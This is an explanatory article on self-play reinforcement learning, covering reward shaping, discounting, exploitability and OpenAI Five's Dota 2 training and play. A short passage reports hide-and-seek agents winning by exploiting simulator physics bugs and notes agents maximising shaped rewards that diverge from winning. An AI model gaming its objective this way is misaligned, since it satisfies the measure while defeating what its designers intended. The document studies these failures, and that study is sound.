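# What self-play agents learn in complex games, and how they fail

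## How self-play trains an agent and what it guarantees

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies of itself, either the current version or versions saved earlier in training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Researchers have used self-play for backgammon, chess, Go and poker, and later for video games such as Dota 2, where two teams of five fight over a map, and StarCraft II, where each player builds an economy and an army in real time. Several of these programs have beaten professional players.

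### Policies, rewards and the discount factor

The *agent* is the program that plays the game. At each time step it receives an observation, which in most video games covers only part of the map, and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the function that maps what it has observed to probabilities over its actions, and nowadays this function is a neural network. Given one observation, the network might put 70% on attacking, 20% on retreating and 10% on waiting, and the agent then picks an action at random with those probabilities. The game advances and returns a *reward*, which is a number. The designer sets the reward function but not the behaviour. Ding (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, that even a simple reward function can lead to a complex strategy, because actions change later situations and the other players' behaviour changes too.

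In a competitive game the obvious reward is a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss. The trouble is that a beginner, whose moves are close to random, may never win anything. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, ran into this with simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that wrestled, raced and took penalty kicks. The winner got +1000 and the loser −1000, but a humanoid that cannot yet stand will hardly ever kick a ball past a defender by accident. So they added a *shaped reward*, meaning extra reward for intermediate results such as standing up or getting closer to the goal, and then faded it out. At step t the agent received

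r_t = α_t · s_t + (1 − α_t) · R

where s_t is the shaped reward, R is the reward for the final result (zero until the last step) and α_t is a weight that falls steadily to zero. The shaped part typically lasted for only 10–15% of training. The fading matters, since an agent that goes on earning points for walking has an incentive to walk when it should be winning.

Training aims to maximize the sum of all rewards in a game, with later rewards counting less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the total is r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 and so on. Bansal and colleagues used γ = 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than 1%. By a common rule of thumb, the *horizon*, the span over which rewards still count appreciably, is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 200 here.

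The discount factor γ determines which sacrifices an agent can learn to make. Suppose the agent can give up one point now and get two points back later. With γ = 0.995, the exchange raises the discounted total only if the two points arrive within 138 steps; with γ = 0.999, the limit is 692. The horizon in seconds or minutes depends on both γ and how much game time each step covers, which is a separate design choice. With a short horizon, a sacrifice looks like a loss if its benefits take minutes to arrive.

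Bansal and colleagues turned scores into better play with *policy-gradient* training, a family of methods in which the current network plays a large batch of games. For each action, the algorithm computes an *advantage*, which is how much better the discounted total turned out than a second network had predicted from that position. It then shifts the policy network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The update follows the average of A_t ∇ log π(a_t | o_t), where A_t is the advantage and π(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t after observation o_t. Ding shows that subtracting the prediction reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. The noise is large because, after a win, blunders get credit along with the good moves, and this error averages out only over many games. Bansal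 and colleagues collected 409,600 time steps for each round of updates.

They also used a refinement, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (20% in their case) away from its old value in one round. The policy therefore improves by small changes to what it already does, and an action that it almost never tries is almost never reinforced. Go programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, instead train their networks to imitate the result of a look-ahead search, but they too learn from positions reached in their own play.

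### The loop, and why the difficulty fits

Self-play wraps a loop around this procedure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general version that covers most published systems:

1. Pick an opponent from a store of policies.
2. Play a batch of games against it.
3. Score the games and update the policy in training.
4. Add the new policy to the store and start again.

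The designer's main choice is how to pick the opponent in the first step. The simplest rule always picks the latest version, another picks uniformly from all stored versions, and rules in between sample only from the more recent ones. Bansal and colleagues compared the two extremes on a race between two simulated ants. When the ants trained against the latest opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against random old versions was steadier and produced more robust policies. However, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that an agent training against old versions can waste a large share of its games on opponents far weaker than itself and learn little from them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, therefore weighted the choice by how hard each opponent was to beat.

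Self-play keeps the difficulty of training matched to the agent's skill. If an agent loses every game or wins every game, its actions all look equally bad or equally good, and the advantages shrink towards zero. The variance of a win-or-lose result with win probability p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 for p = 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 for p = 0.01. Even matches therefore carry the most information, and an agent is always evenly matched with a copy of itself. Bansal and colleagues say that, at any level of skill, an environment full of agents of that level has the right difficulty. Self-play also changes the kind of task an agent faces. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek. Each new strategy by one team created a new problem for the other, a process they call an *autocurriculum*.

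But an even match doesn't show how well the agent plays, because in a symmetric game any policy scores 50% against a copy of itself. Baker and colleagues therefore warn that reward is a poor measure of progress, since a flat curve can mean that both sides are improving together or that both have stalled. Ratings such as Elo, computed from games between different versions of the agent, can distinguish these two cases, but they still compare the agent only with other versions of itself. If no version has ever tried a certain attack, the ratings don't show whether the agent can defend against it.

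### Rock, paper, scissors

The standard terms for such weaknesses come from game theory and can be defined using rock-paper-scissors. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move one third of the time, and a player who deviates alone still averages zero. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the average score that perfect play guarantees against any opponent, and an equilibrium policy never averages less than that value. The value of a symmetric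 game is zero. This guarantee is purely defensive, so an equilibrium policy may fail to exploit a weak opponent. For example, the one-third mix averages zero against a player who always chooses rock, even though paper would win every time.

The *exploitability* of a policy is how much a best response wins against it, on average, beyond the value of the game. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins 50% of games and loses 25%, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always choosing rock would average 0 and always choosing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25. Yet the player averages zero against a copy of itself, as a perfect player would.

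The opponent that wins those 0.25 points a game is a weak player. It always plays paper, so it loses every game to constant scissors, which gives it an exploitability of 1, four times that of its victim. The victim, in turn, beats constant scissors by 0.25 points a game. This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, is called *non-transitivity*. Where it holds, no ranking by strength can predict who beats whom, and a win over a strong agent is no evidence of general skill.

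In a large game such as Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible states, nobody can compute the best response. Researchers can instead freeze an agent, train an opponent specifically against it, and measure how much the opponent wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to a leading Go program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They note that the result is a lower bound on exploitability, meaning that the agent is at least that exploitable. A failed attack supports a much weaker conclusion, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

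Non-transitivity also breaks the simplest form of the training loop, in which each new version is trained to beat the latest one. If the first version always chooses rock, the second learns to always choose paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth is as exploitable as the first. This kind of self-play assumes that a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains. With neural networks, this assumption usually fails because the agent forgets. As *MAESTRO* (2023) describes, an agent that stops meeting an old strategy loses the ability to counter it.

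This kind of cycling also occurs in trained networks. In an experiment in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), one agent chose hidden goals in a small test world and another had to cope with them. The equilibrium required the first agent to randomise widely, but under plain self-play the policies were nearly deterministic for most of training and cycled without converging.

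Researchers disagree about how much cycles matter in expert-level play. Wang and colleagues cite Czarnecki and others, who argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, so cycles would mostly affect beginners. But the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained beat a superhuman program and lost to human amateurs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that cycles mostly affect beginners.

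### What the theorems cover

One remedy for cycling is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player responds to the opponent's average policy over all past rounds rather than to the latest policy. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player's average strategy can converge even though its latest move does not. If a single player opens with rock and then always plays the best response to the average of its own past moves, breaking ties in favour of a move it has not just played, its first ten moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. The average is then 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.1, and this figure keeps falling as the rounds go on. The latest move is still a single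 predictable choice with an exploitability of 1.

Sampling opponents uniformly from the store imitates this scheme, and Zhang and colleagues list it as *fictitious self-play*. It makes training more robust, but the theorem assumes several conditions that a large system does not meet.

Convergence requires the responses to be best responses or, under the relaxed condition in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), to become best responses in the limit. Policy-gradient training does not guarantee this, because it finds improvements near the current policy and may settle well short of the best response. A more general method, policy space response oracles (PSRO), solves a small game between the stored policies and trains a response to the solution. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, its guarantee also assumes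 exact best responses, as well as exact equilibria of the small game.

The theorem for fictitious play applies to the average of all the policies and places no limit on how exploitable the newest one is. A team that trains against old opponents but enters its newest network in matches is therefore using fictitious play without the averaging that the theorem requires. Storing the average of millions of network updates is awkward, and engineers usually want one network that plays well today.

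Even with both conditions met, convergence could take very long. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the number of rounds fictitious play needs can grow exponentially. Ding adds that the problem is worse in games with many steps, because a complete plan must specify a choice for every situation, and the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. In a game like Go or Dota 2, training covers only the tiny fraction of situations that the agent's own play leads to, and the network extrapolates to the rest. Situations unlike those in training are *out-of-distribution*, and the theory doesn't constrain what the policy does in them.

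The last gap is that the convergence result covers two individual players, not teams. A five-against-five match is zero-sum between the teams, and each team would count as one player if one controller ran all five heroes with a shared view of the map. Five agents that act on separate observations don't count as one player, and an equilibrium among individuals rules out only gains that one agent can make alone. Suppose an attack succeeds if two teammates both join it and fails if only one does. Both staying home can then be an equilibrium, since neither gains by attacking alone, even though they would do better by attacking together.

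The theorems explain why self-play might produce robust agents, but they don't come close to covering the systems that people build. Ding considers it "highly unclear" whether the policies in many well-known systems would survive an opponent that studies and adapts to them, and observes that most of that work, apart from poker, measured success against fixed agents, against average humans or in a few games with experts. A few exhibition games can show that an agent is strong, but measuring how exploitable it is requires an opponent with the time and motive to look for weaknesses.

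### Emergent behaviour and three ways to fail

Writers on self-play often call a strategy *emergent*, which here means that nobody programmed it and no term of the reward directly rewards it. In the hide-and-seek game of Baker and colleagues, the reward depended on whether a seeker could see a hider, with a penalty for straying too far from the play area. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes even though they got no reward for touching them.

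Shaped rewards make it harder to tell which skills emerged from self-play and which were rewarded directly. Bansal and colleagues list running, ducking and fooling opponents among the skills their agents learned. Their early shaped reward included a term for forward velocity, so running is a doubtful example of emergence, while ducking and fooling are better candidates. In the penalty shoot-out, a successful defender got an extra 500 points if it had touched the ball, so ball contact is also a poor example. It is worth checking what the reward encouraged before crediting an agent with discovering a surprising strategy.

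The failures of self-play agents come in three kinds, with different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

An agent may lose when an opponent does something that the agent's copies never did, often something no good player would do, and the agent responds badly. This is exploitability as defined above, and a true equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game would be safe from it on average. Training against more varied opponents should help, but experiments are needed to show how much.

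An agent may win by exploiting a flaw in the simulator's physics or in the rules as coded. Baker and colleagues, for example, saw hiders leave the play area behind a shield of boxes. Such an agent still does well by the measure it was trained on, because the bug is part of the game it was trained to win. Solving the game better would not fix this and would probably make it worse, since a perfect policy would use the bug whenever that helped it win.

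An agent may also fail with unfamiliar partners. Two copies of one policy can settle on any convention that works for them, much as two people in a narrow corridor can avoid a collision by both keeping right. If that policy meets a partner who keeps left, the two collide every time, even though the policy's training score was perfect. Exploitability does not capture this failure because it measures what an opponent can win, and this partner is trying to cooperate.

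## OpenAI Five in Dota 2: what it learned to trade

OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. OpenAI trained it by self-play, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how. People who played or watched it noticed that it made exchanges most human teams avoid, such as spending gold early in a game to revive dead heroes. Some of these exchanges may have barely reduced the rewards counted in its training, even though they look like sacrifices for a later advantage.

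### How Dota 2 works

Dota 2 is played on a square map, with the teams' bases in opposite corners. A team wins by destroying the *ancient*, a building in the other team's base. Each of the ten players controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called *lanes* connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and small computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* walk down them in a constant stream. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and they spend the gold on items that make them stronger. Killing creeps for gold is called *farming*. A hero who is farming isn't fighting enemy heroes or attacking towers, so a team constantly has to choose between getting stronger and using the strength it has.

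Each team has a *safe lane*, where its heroes can farm with less risk. It is the bottom lane for one team and the top lane for the other. Some heroes, called *supports*, usually leave most of the gold to stronger teammates.

A hero that dies is out of the game for a while. *Buyback* lets the player pay gold to revive the hero at once. That gold can no longer buy items, and the player has to wait before using buyback again. Human teams typically don't buy back early in a game, according to the gaming site Player.One.

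### Five copies of one network

The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could find out, such as positions and health, rather than the screen image. On an average step, it had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions to choose from, depending on the hero.

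The policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters. Most of them were in an *LSTM*, a kind of network that retains information from earlier observations by carrying an internal state from one step to the next. Five identical copies of the policy, each with its own internal state, controlled the five heroes. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they see, so the copies received nearly the same observations, along with an input that identified each copy's hero. The network also pooled part of the processed input across the copies, so each could respond to what the others received.

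OpenAI trained the network with PPO, starting from random parameters. The latest version played itself in 80% of the training games and an older version in the other 20%. Each older version i had a quality score q_i and was chosen with probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). When the latest version beat version i, q_i dropped by 0.01/(N·p_i), where N is the number of stored versions. When it lost, q_i didn't change. As a result, the agent kept playing older versions that could still beat it and rarely played those it always beat. Berner and colleagues included old opponents to prevent the forgetting described above, which they call "strategy collapse".

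The training run began on 30 June 2018 and ended on 22 April 2019. By the match against OG it had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. This counts only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the computing cost. OpenAI (2019) put the agent's experience at about 45,000 years of play. The game and the network changed during those ten months, and the team carried the learned parameters over into each new version, a procedure they call *surgery*. They then trained a second agent, *Rerun*, from scratch under the final settings. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

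The agent played a restricted version of the game. It could use 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI left out items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items a hero bought, which ones it kept at hand, the order in which its abilities improved, and the actions of the *courier*, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

A script also controlled buyback until 14 December 2018, so only buybacks after that date can count as learned. When the team first gave the network full control of buyback, it used the action worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to games in which both sides misused it. The team then introduced the action gradually, starting from 0% of training games. Even so, the paper's acknowledgements credit Adam Michalik with a "buyback saving strategy". The purchasing rules presumably held back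 some gold for buyback, in which case the network chose when to spend gold that a human-written rule had saved.

### What the reward paid for

OpenAI's staff set the shaped reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2 and made only small changes later. These are its main terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outer tower | +2.25 | Whole team |
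| Destroying a second or third tower in a lane | +3 or +4.5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | +0.002 | That hero |
| Spending one unit of gold on items | +0.0006 | That hero |
| Going from no health to full health | +2 | That hero |

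The −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy only partly offsets the reward for the large amount of gold and experience the kill brings. For buildings, two-thirds of the reward arrives gradually as the building loses health, and the rest when it falls. A hero is rewarded for gold when it gains it, and keeps that reward even if it later spends or loses the gold.

Before using these amounts, the system subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, which made the rewards zero-sum. Otherwise, both teams could have collected high rewards by farming without fighting each other. In the June post that introduced the system, OpenAI (2018) says it subtracted the average to prevent such "positive-sum situations."

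The second adjustment was for game time. Heroes become far more powerful during a game and collect gold and kills faster, so late rewards would otherwise dominate training. The system therefore multiplied every reward except the one for the final result:

ρ → ρ × 0.6^(T/10 min)

Here ρ is the reward and T is the time since the game began. An outer tower is worth 1.35 points after ten minutes and 0.49 after thirty. The correction makes sense for gold, which comes in faster as the game goes on. But the basic reward for a tower is fixed, so the agent earned more for destroying the same tower early, whether or not this improved its chance of winning.

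The last adjustment determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If ρ_i is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the hero received

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 called *team spirit*. At τ = 0, a hero that dies loses 1 point and its teammates lose nothing. At τ = 0.3, it loses 0.76 and each teammate loses 0.06. At τ = 1, all five lose 0.2. Low values made early training faster because each hero got clearer feedback on its own actions. OpenAI Five started at 0.3 and ended at 1, where a hero has as much reason to help a teammate earn a reward as to earn it alone.

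### How far ahead a reward counts

The horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps is the sum of the discount weights of all future steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …. If each step covers T seconds of game time, the horizon in seconds is

H = T/(1 − γ)

In OpenAI Five, T was 0.133 seconds, so the value γ = 0.995 from the wrestling experiments above would have given a horizon of 27 seconds, far too short for most decisions in Dota 2. The system OpenAI described in June 2018 raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its value, from 46 seconds to about five minutes. The run that produced the final agent ended with a horizon of 840 seconds, or a half-life of nearly ten minutes.

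A simple trade illustrates the difference. It uses the rewards in the table but ignores the zero-sum subtraction, team spirit and side effects such as the gold that the enemy earns for a kill. Suppose a hero dies now, at a cost of 1 point, and this allows its team to destroy an outer tower five minutes later for 2.25 points. The time weighting reduces the tower's reward by a factor of 0.6^0.5, or 0.77, relative to the death, which leaves 1.74 points. Discounting then gives the following results:

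| Setting | Discount after five minutes | Tower's value now | Value minus the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46-second half-life | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| Five-minute half-life | 0.50 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| 840-second horizon | 0.70 | 1.22 | +0.22 |

The sacrifice is worthwhile only at the longest setting. To make up for the death, the tower would have to fall within 51 seconds of it with the 46-second half-life, within 4.3 minutes with the five-minute half-life, or within 6.6 minutes with the 840-second horizon.

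Team spirit (τ) can make the trade worthwhile at the five-minute half-life too, because every hero receives the full tower reward while the dying hero bears only part of the loss. At τ = 0.3, that hero loses 0.76 points for a tower worth 0.87. The trade is never worthwhile at the 46-second half-life, because even at τ = 1 the hero loses 0.2 points for a tower worth 0.02.

Longer horizons also improved the agent's results. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training at several horizons and measured how often each new version beat the starting one. Win rates rose up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. They conclude that training could assign credit correctly over such spans. A longer horizon also moves the training objective closer to winning, which is what the test measured, and this simpler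 cause may explain part of the gain. A win 20 minutes away counts for about 0.1% of its value at a horizon of 180 seconds and for 19% at 12 minutes.

The longest horizon also turned out to be unnecessary. Rerun never went beyond 360 seconds and still beat the final OpenAI Five almost every time. Berner and colleagues list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important".

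### How training connects an action to a reward minutes later

The training procedure never looked at five minutes of play at once. Game data arrived in pieces of about 34 seconds, and updates to the LSTM's memory traced causes back over only 16 steps, or about two seconds. The *value network*, the part that predicts the discounted sum of future rewards, had to bridge the gap. At each step the algorithm computed how much better things had gone than predicted:

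δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

where V_t is the prediction at step t. The advantage of an action was a weighted sum of these differences over the following steps, with weights that fell by about 5% per step. It therefore covered roughly 20 steps, or less than three seconds.

When a hero died to win a tower five minutes later, the tower's reward did not reach that action directly. The value network first had to learn, over many games, that positions like the one after the sacrifice tend to lead to towers. Its prediction would then rise within seconds of the sacrifice, and the policy would learn to repeat the move. An agent can learn a long-term trade this way without representing the later tower, because it only has to recognise good positions.

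A long horizon also doesn't help if the agent never comes across the reward. Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, gives a large reward to a team that can kill it. Early versions of the agent were much too weak to do so, and by the time they were strong enough they would have learned to stay away. So OpenAI randomised Roshan's health in training, which sometimes made it easy to kill. At one stage the agents tended to walk down a single lane as a group of five and fight anyone they met. This brought rewards quickly but gave up the gold in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to random lanes in training and penalising them for leaving, but in a later comparison, this turned out to have made little difference.

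Rerun also failed to learn one trade. The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and the enemy can pick it up. Rerun's rating fell as it began to use Rapiers, but kept rising when Berner and colleagues banned the item. They suspect that Rapiers made the rewards so variable that the value network could no longer predict them. The original agent had avoided this problem, possibly because it got access to the item only after team spirit had reached 1.

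### The strategies and when they appeared

OpenAI's June 2018 post describes a smaller predecessor that had just begun to beat amateur teams. This version repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to control the enemy's, which moved the fighting to places that were harder for the opponents to defend. Professional teams had adopted the same tactic only in the preceding few years. The commentator William Lee, known as Blitz, said he had learned it from a professional team after eight years of play. The agent also ambushed opponents who had strayed too far forward and attacked towers in groups before the other side could organise. Unlike most human teams, it gave support heroes a lot of gold and experience early. According to OpenAI, this let the team reach full strength sooner and finish the game quickly.

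The agent went through several styles of play during the training run that led to the OG match. Early on, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources. If it won them, the game often ended in less than 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided fighting, the agent fell behind and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. Later it began to concentrate gold on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, a change from the June habit. It still attacked hard when ahead, but when behind it now avoided fights and gathered resources.

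In April 2019 the agent still played differently from humans in some ways. It moved heroes between lanes more often, and it attacked with heroes that had little health left when most people would retreat. It was also quicker to use consumable items and abilities that take a long time to recharge, which humans tend to save for a better opportunity. Berner and colleagues base this account on comments from human players. They warn that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

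The first game against OG shows several of these habits. OG chose an unusual line-up to exploit the agent's supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. The game was close early on, but the agent kept winning group fights, often with heroes that survived with very little health. It also bought back dead heroes early. Player.One reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote during the event that human opponents in test matches regularly laughed at the buybacks and then lost. The first game against OG lasted 38 minutes and the second 21.

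Two wins are not enough evidence that the buybacks caused them. Irpan (2019), a researcher who wrote about the match the next day, thought early buybacks might have value but that it was equally possible the agent was "just playing weird".

### Reading predictions from the network's memory

OpenAI's researchers looked for plans in the LSTM's internal state by training small extra networks, called prediction heads, to predict later events from it. One predicted whether the team would win, another how a hero's wealth would rank within its team at the end of the game, and others which enemy buildings the hero would soon help to destroy. Training the win-probability head had a very small effect on the main network, and training the other heads could not change it at all, so if a head makes good predictions, the information was already in the agent's memory.

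OpenAI (2018) reported the first results in August, after a public match against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals. The agent's predicted chance of winning was 95% before the first game and 76% before the second, and it won both. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the agent. Its predicted chance before that game was 2.9%, and it lost. OpenAI also used these predictions to choose heroes, searching for the line-up with the best predicted chance against the opponent's best replies.

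In the first game against OG, the agent's predicted chance of winning dropped at about five minutes, when OG killed several heroes. At about 18 minutes the agent killed three opponents in a row, gathered its heroes in the middle lane and predicted a 95% chance of winning. OG was slightly ahead in kills at around that time, 19 to 16 (The Register, 2019), so the prediction evidently depended on more than the kill count. The agent won 20 minutes later. Its accurate prediction doesn't show that it had a plan, because a spectator can judge who is winning without knowing how to play.

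The predictions about buildings are closer to plans. In the same game, two heroes attacked a tower at the bottom of the map, and the heads' predictions that they would help destroy it went up. When OG's heroes chased the two away, the predictions fell back to zero. In several cases the heads predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and all five did. In a few cases the predictions left out one or two heroes, and the replay shows those heroes busy in another part of the map.

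In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), Raiman, Zhang and Wolski tested this more systematically on 1,000 self-play games. They trained similar networks on the internal states of versions from different points in training. With later versions, the networks could predict events correctly further in advance, and they found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. For instance, in the first OG game, the network predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the abstract, they claim planning "minutes" ahead, which is more than these results support.

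Even the shorter claim is open to doubt. Heroes walking towards a tower will probably attack it, and the LSTM's state contains their positions, so the predictions may rely on those. Raiman and colleagues did not test whether the state predicts attacks better than the raw observations do. Nor did they alter the state to see whether the heroes would choose a different target, which would be stronger evidence that the agent acts on this information. Their method also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and these predictions kept improving until the end of training. The agent does not decide what its enemy attacks, so the method picks up forecasts as well as intentions. The results show that the agent's memory contained information about the next minute or so, but not that it held plans extending over the five minutes of the sacrifice calculated above.

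### What the rewards alone could explain

The reward table and the scripts could also explain much of the unusual behaviour, with little foresight. OpenAI's June post cites the agent's preference for attacking towers over farming as a sign that it was optimising over a long horizon. But every hero gets 2.25 points for an outer tower, as much as for 375 gold each, and gets most of those points while the tower is still losing health, so an agent with a short horizon would often make the same choice.

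The agent loses little reward by using buyback, for a similar reason. Suppose buyback costs 500 gold. The hero earned 3 points for collecting that gold and keeps them after spending it, so the direct loss is at most the 0.3 points it would have received for buying items. In return, the hero is back on the map at once and can earn more gold and experience. It will be weaker later, but this affects training only by lowering the discounted value of future rewards. Human players tend to see an early buyback as a large sacrifice, whereas the agent's training gave the immediate benefit more weight than the later loss.

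Brockman's comments partly support this reading. Reports of the match, including *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* and Player.One's, paraphrase him as saying that the agent favours short-term gains. An early buyback fits that description because it gives up later items for a stronger position now, the reverse of a long-term sacrifice. It can still be good strategy if the extra pressure decides the game.

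The quick use of consumables may have an even simpler cause. For much of the game, the purchasing script automatically replaced any consumable that a hero used. The network did not control these purchases, and spending the gold did not reduce its reward, so it had little incentive to save the item.

Attacks with wounded heroes are a less clear case. The reward for health is curved, so a hero loses more points for the same damage when its health is already low. A hero at 10% health has already lost 1.56 of the 2 points for health. If it dies, it loses the remaining 0.44 plus the 1-point death penalty, or 1.44 points in total, compared with 3 for a hero that goes from full health to death. This smaller loss encourages risks, but it is still substantial. To benefit from such attacks, the agent had to judge well which fights it would survive, and the OG games suggest that it did.

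The rules of the game also explain part of the aggression. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), this led to the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle", because its heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat to heal. The reward may similarly explain why supports got gold early. Heroes received the reward for gold individually, and while team spirit was below 1, a support gained more by taking gold than by leaving it to a teammate.

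Observers disagreed about the agent's foresight even before the OG match. The agent lost two games to professionals in August 2018, and according to the news article *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, it was weak at judging how a game might develop over 10 or 20 minutes. In the second game the human team slowly built up one hero while the other four players kept the agent busy. The games researcher Mike Cook called this a natural style for people but "extreme long-term planning" for bots. In the same article, another researcher, Julian Togelius, asked how anyone could tell long-term strategy from behaviour that merely looks like it. Brockman objected to judging the agent by single mistakes. In an interview for The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, he recalled a semi-professional who blamed an early bot's losses on its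 strange habits. A week later the bot still had those habits and beat him. Brockman concluded that they had not mattered, since training would otherwise have removed them. If he is right, some of the agent's odd behaviour was neither a clever trade nor a weakness.

Training did not remove everything that hurt the agent's chances of winning. While debugging, a member of the team found that setting 128 particular parameters to zero raised the agent's win rate against its unmodified self to about 55%. Berner and colleagues believe that training missed this improvement because the agent was maximising a shaped reward, which stayed about the same after the change.

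The most direct way to separate strategy from reward shaping is to reward only the final result. In OpenAI's one-on-one version of the game, an agent trained this way learned about ten times more slowly than with shaped rewards and reached a semi-professional level, below the best bot trained with them. Berner and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small scale with full teams and a one-hour horizon. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a difference of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG.

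The agent rewarded only for winning learned to coordinate group fights late in the game, so this kind of teamwork can emerge without rewards for gold, kills or towers. Its opening play was less effective. The safe-lane exchange, early gold for supports and early buybacks all happen in the opening, and the experiment gives no evidence that such an agent would discover them.

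## How human teams beat OpenAI Five

People beat OpenAI's Dota 2 agents both before and after the agents defeated OG. Players used strange tactics against an early one-on-one bot, outlasted OpenAI Five in long games in 2018, and won 42 of 7,257 public games in April 2019. The agents lost some of these games in situations that self-play had rarely or never produced. Other losses had more ordinary causes, such as a bad choice of heroes or a hand-written rule.

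### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first public Dota 2 agent played a reduced version of the game, with one hero on each side. It beat several top players during the week of The International 2017, the annual world championship. But OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the professional Pajkatt won a game on the Monday by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when an enemy uses abilities, and its owner can turn the charges into health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and healed himself with the wand. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but its training games used a few dozen approved item sequences, and it had never faced an early wand.

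OpenAI added the wand purchase to the list and continued the self-play. This one addition was enough for the bot to learn, by Thursday, to cast its damage spells out of the opponent's sight. Sumail, a top one-on-one player, pointed this out to the developers. They hadn't known that an ability used out of sight gives the wand no charge, so they could not have programmed this defence themselves.

Visitors to the championship then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to win any way they could, and found three ways to beat it. In *creep pulling*, the player attracted the bot's creeps each time a new wave appeared. Dozens of creeps eventually chased the player around the map, and the bot lost its tower. Other players bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made them much faster than the bot at the start. They could then kill it quickly, but they still needed a second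 kill to win. Several very strong players killed the bot early by landing three to five damage spells in a row, which relied more on skill than on a new strategy.

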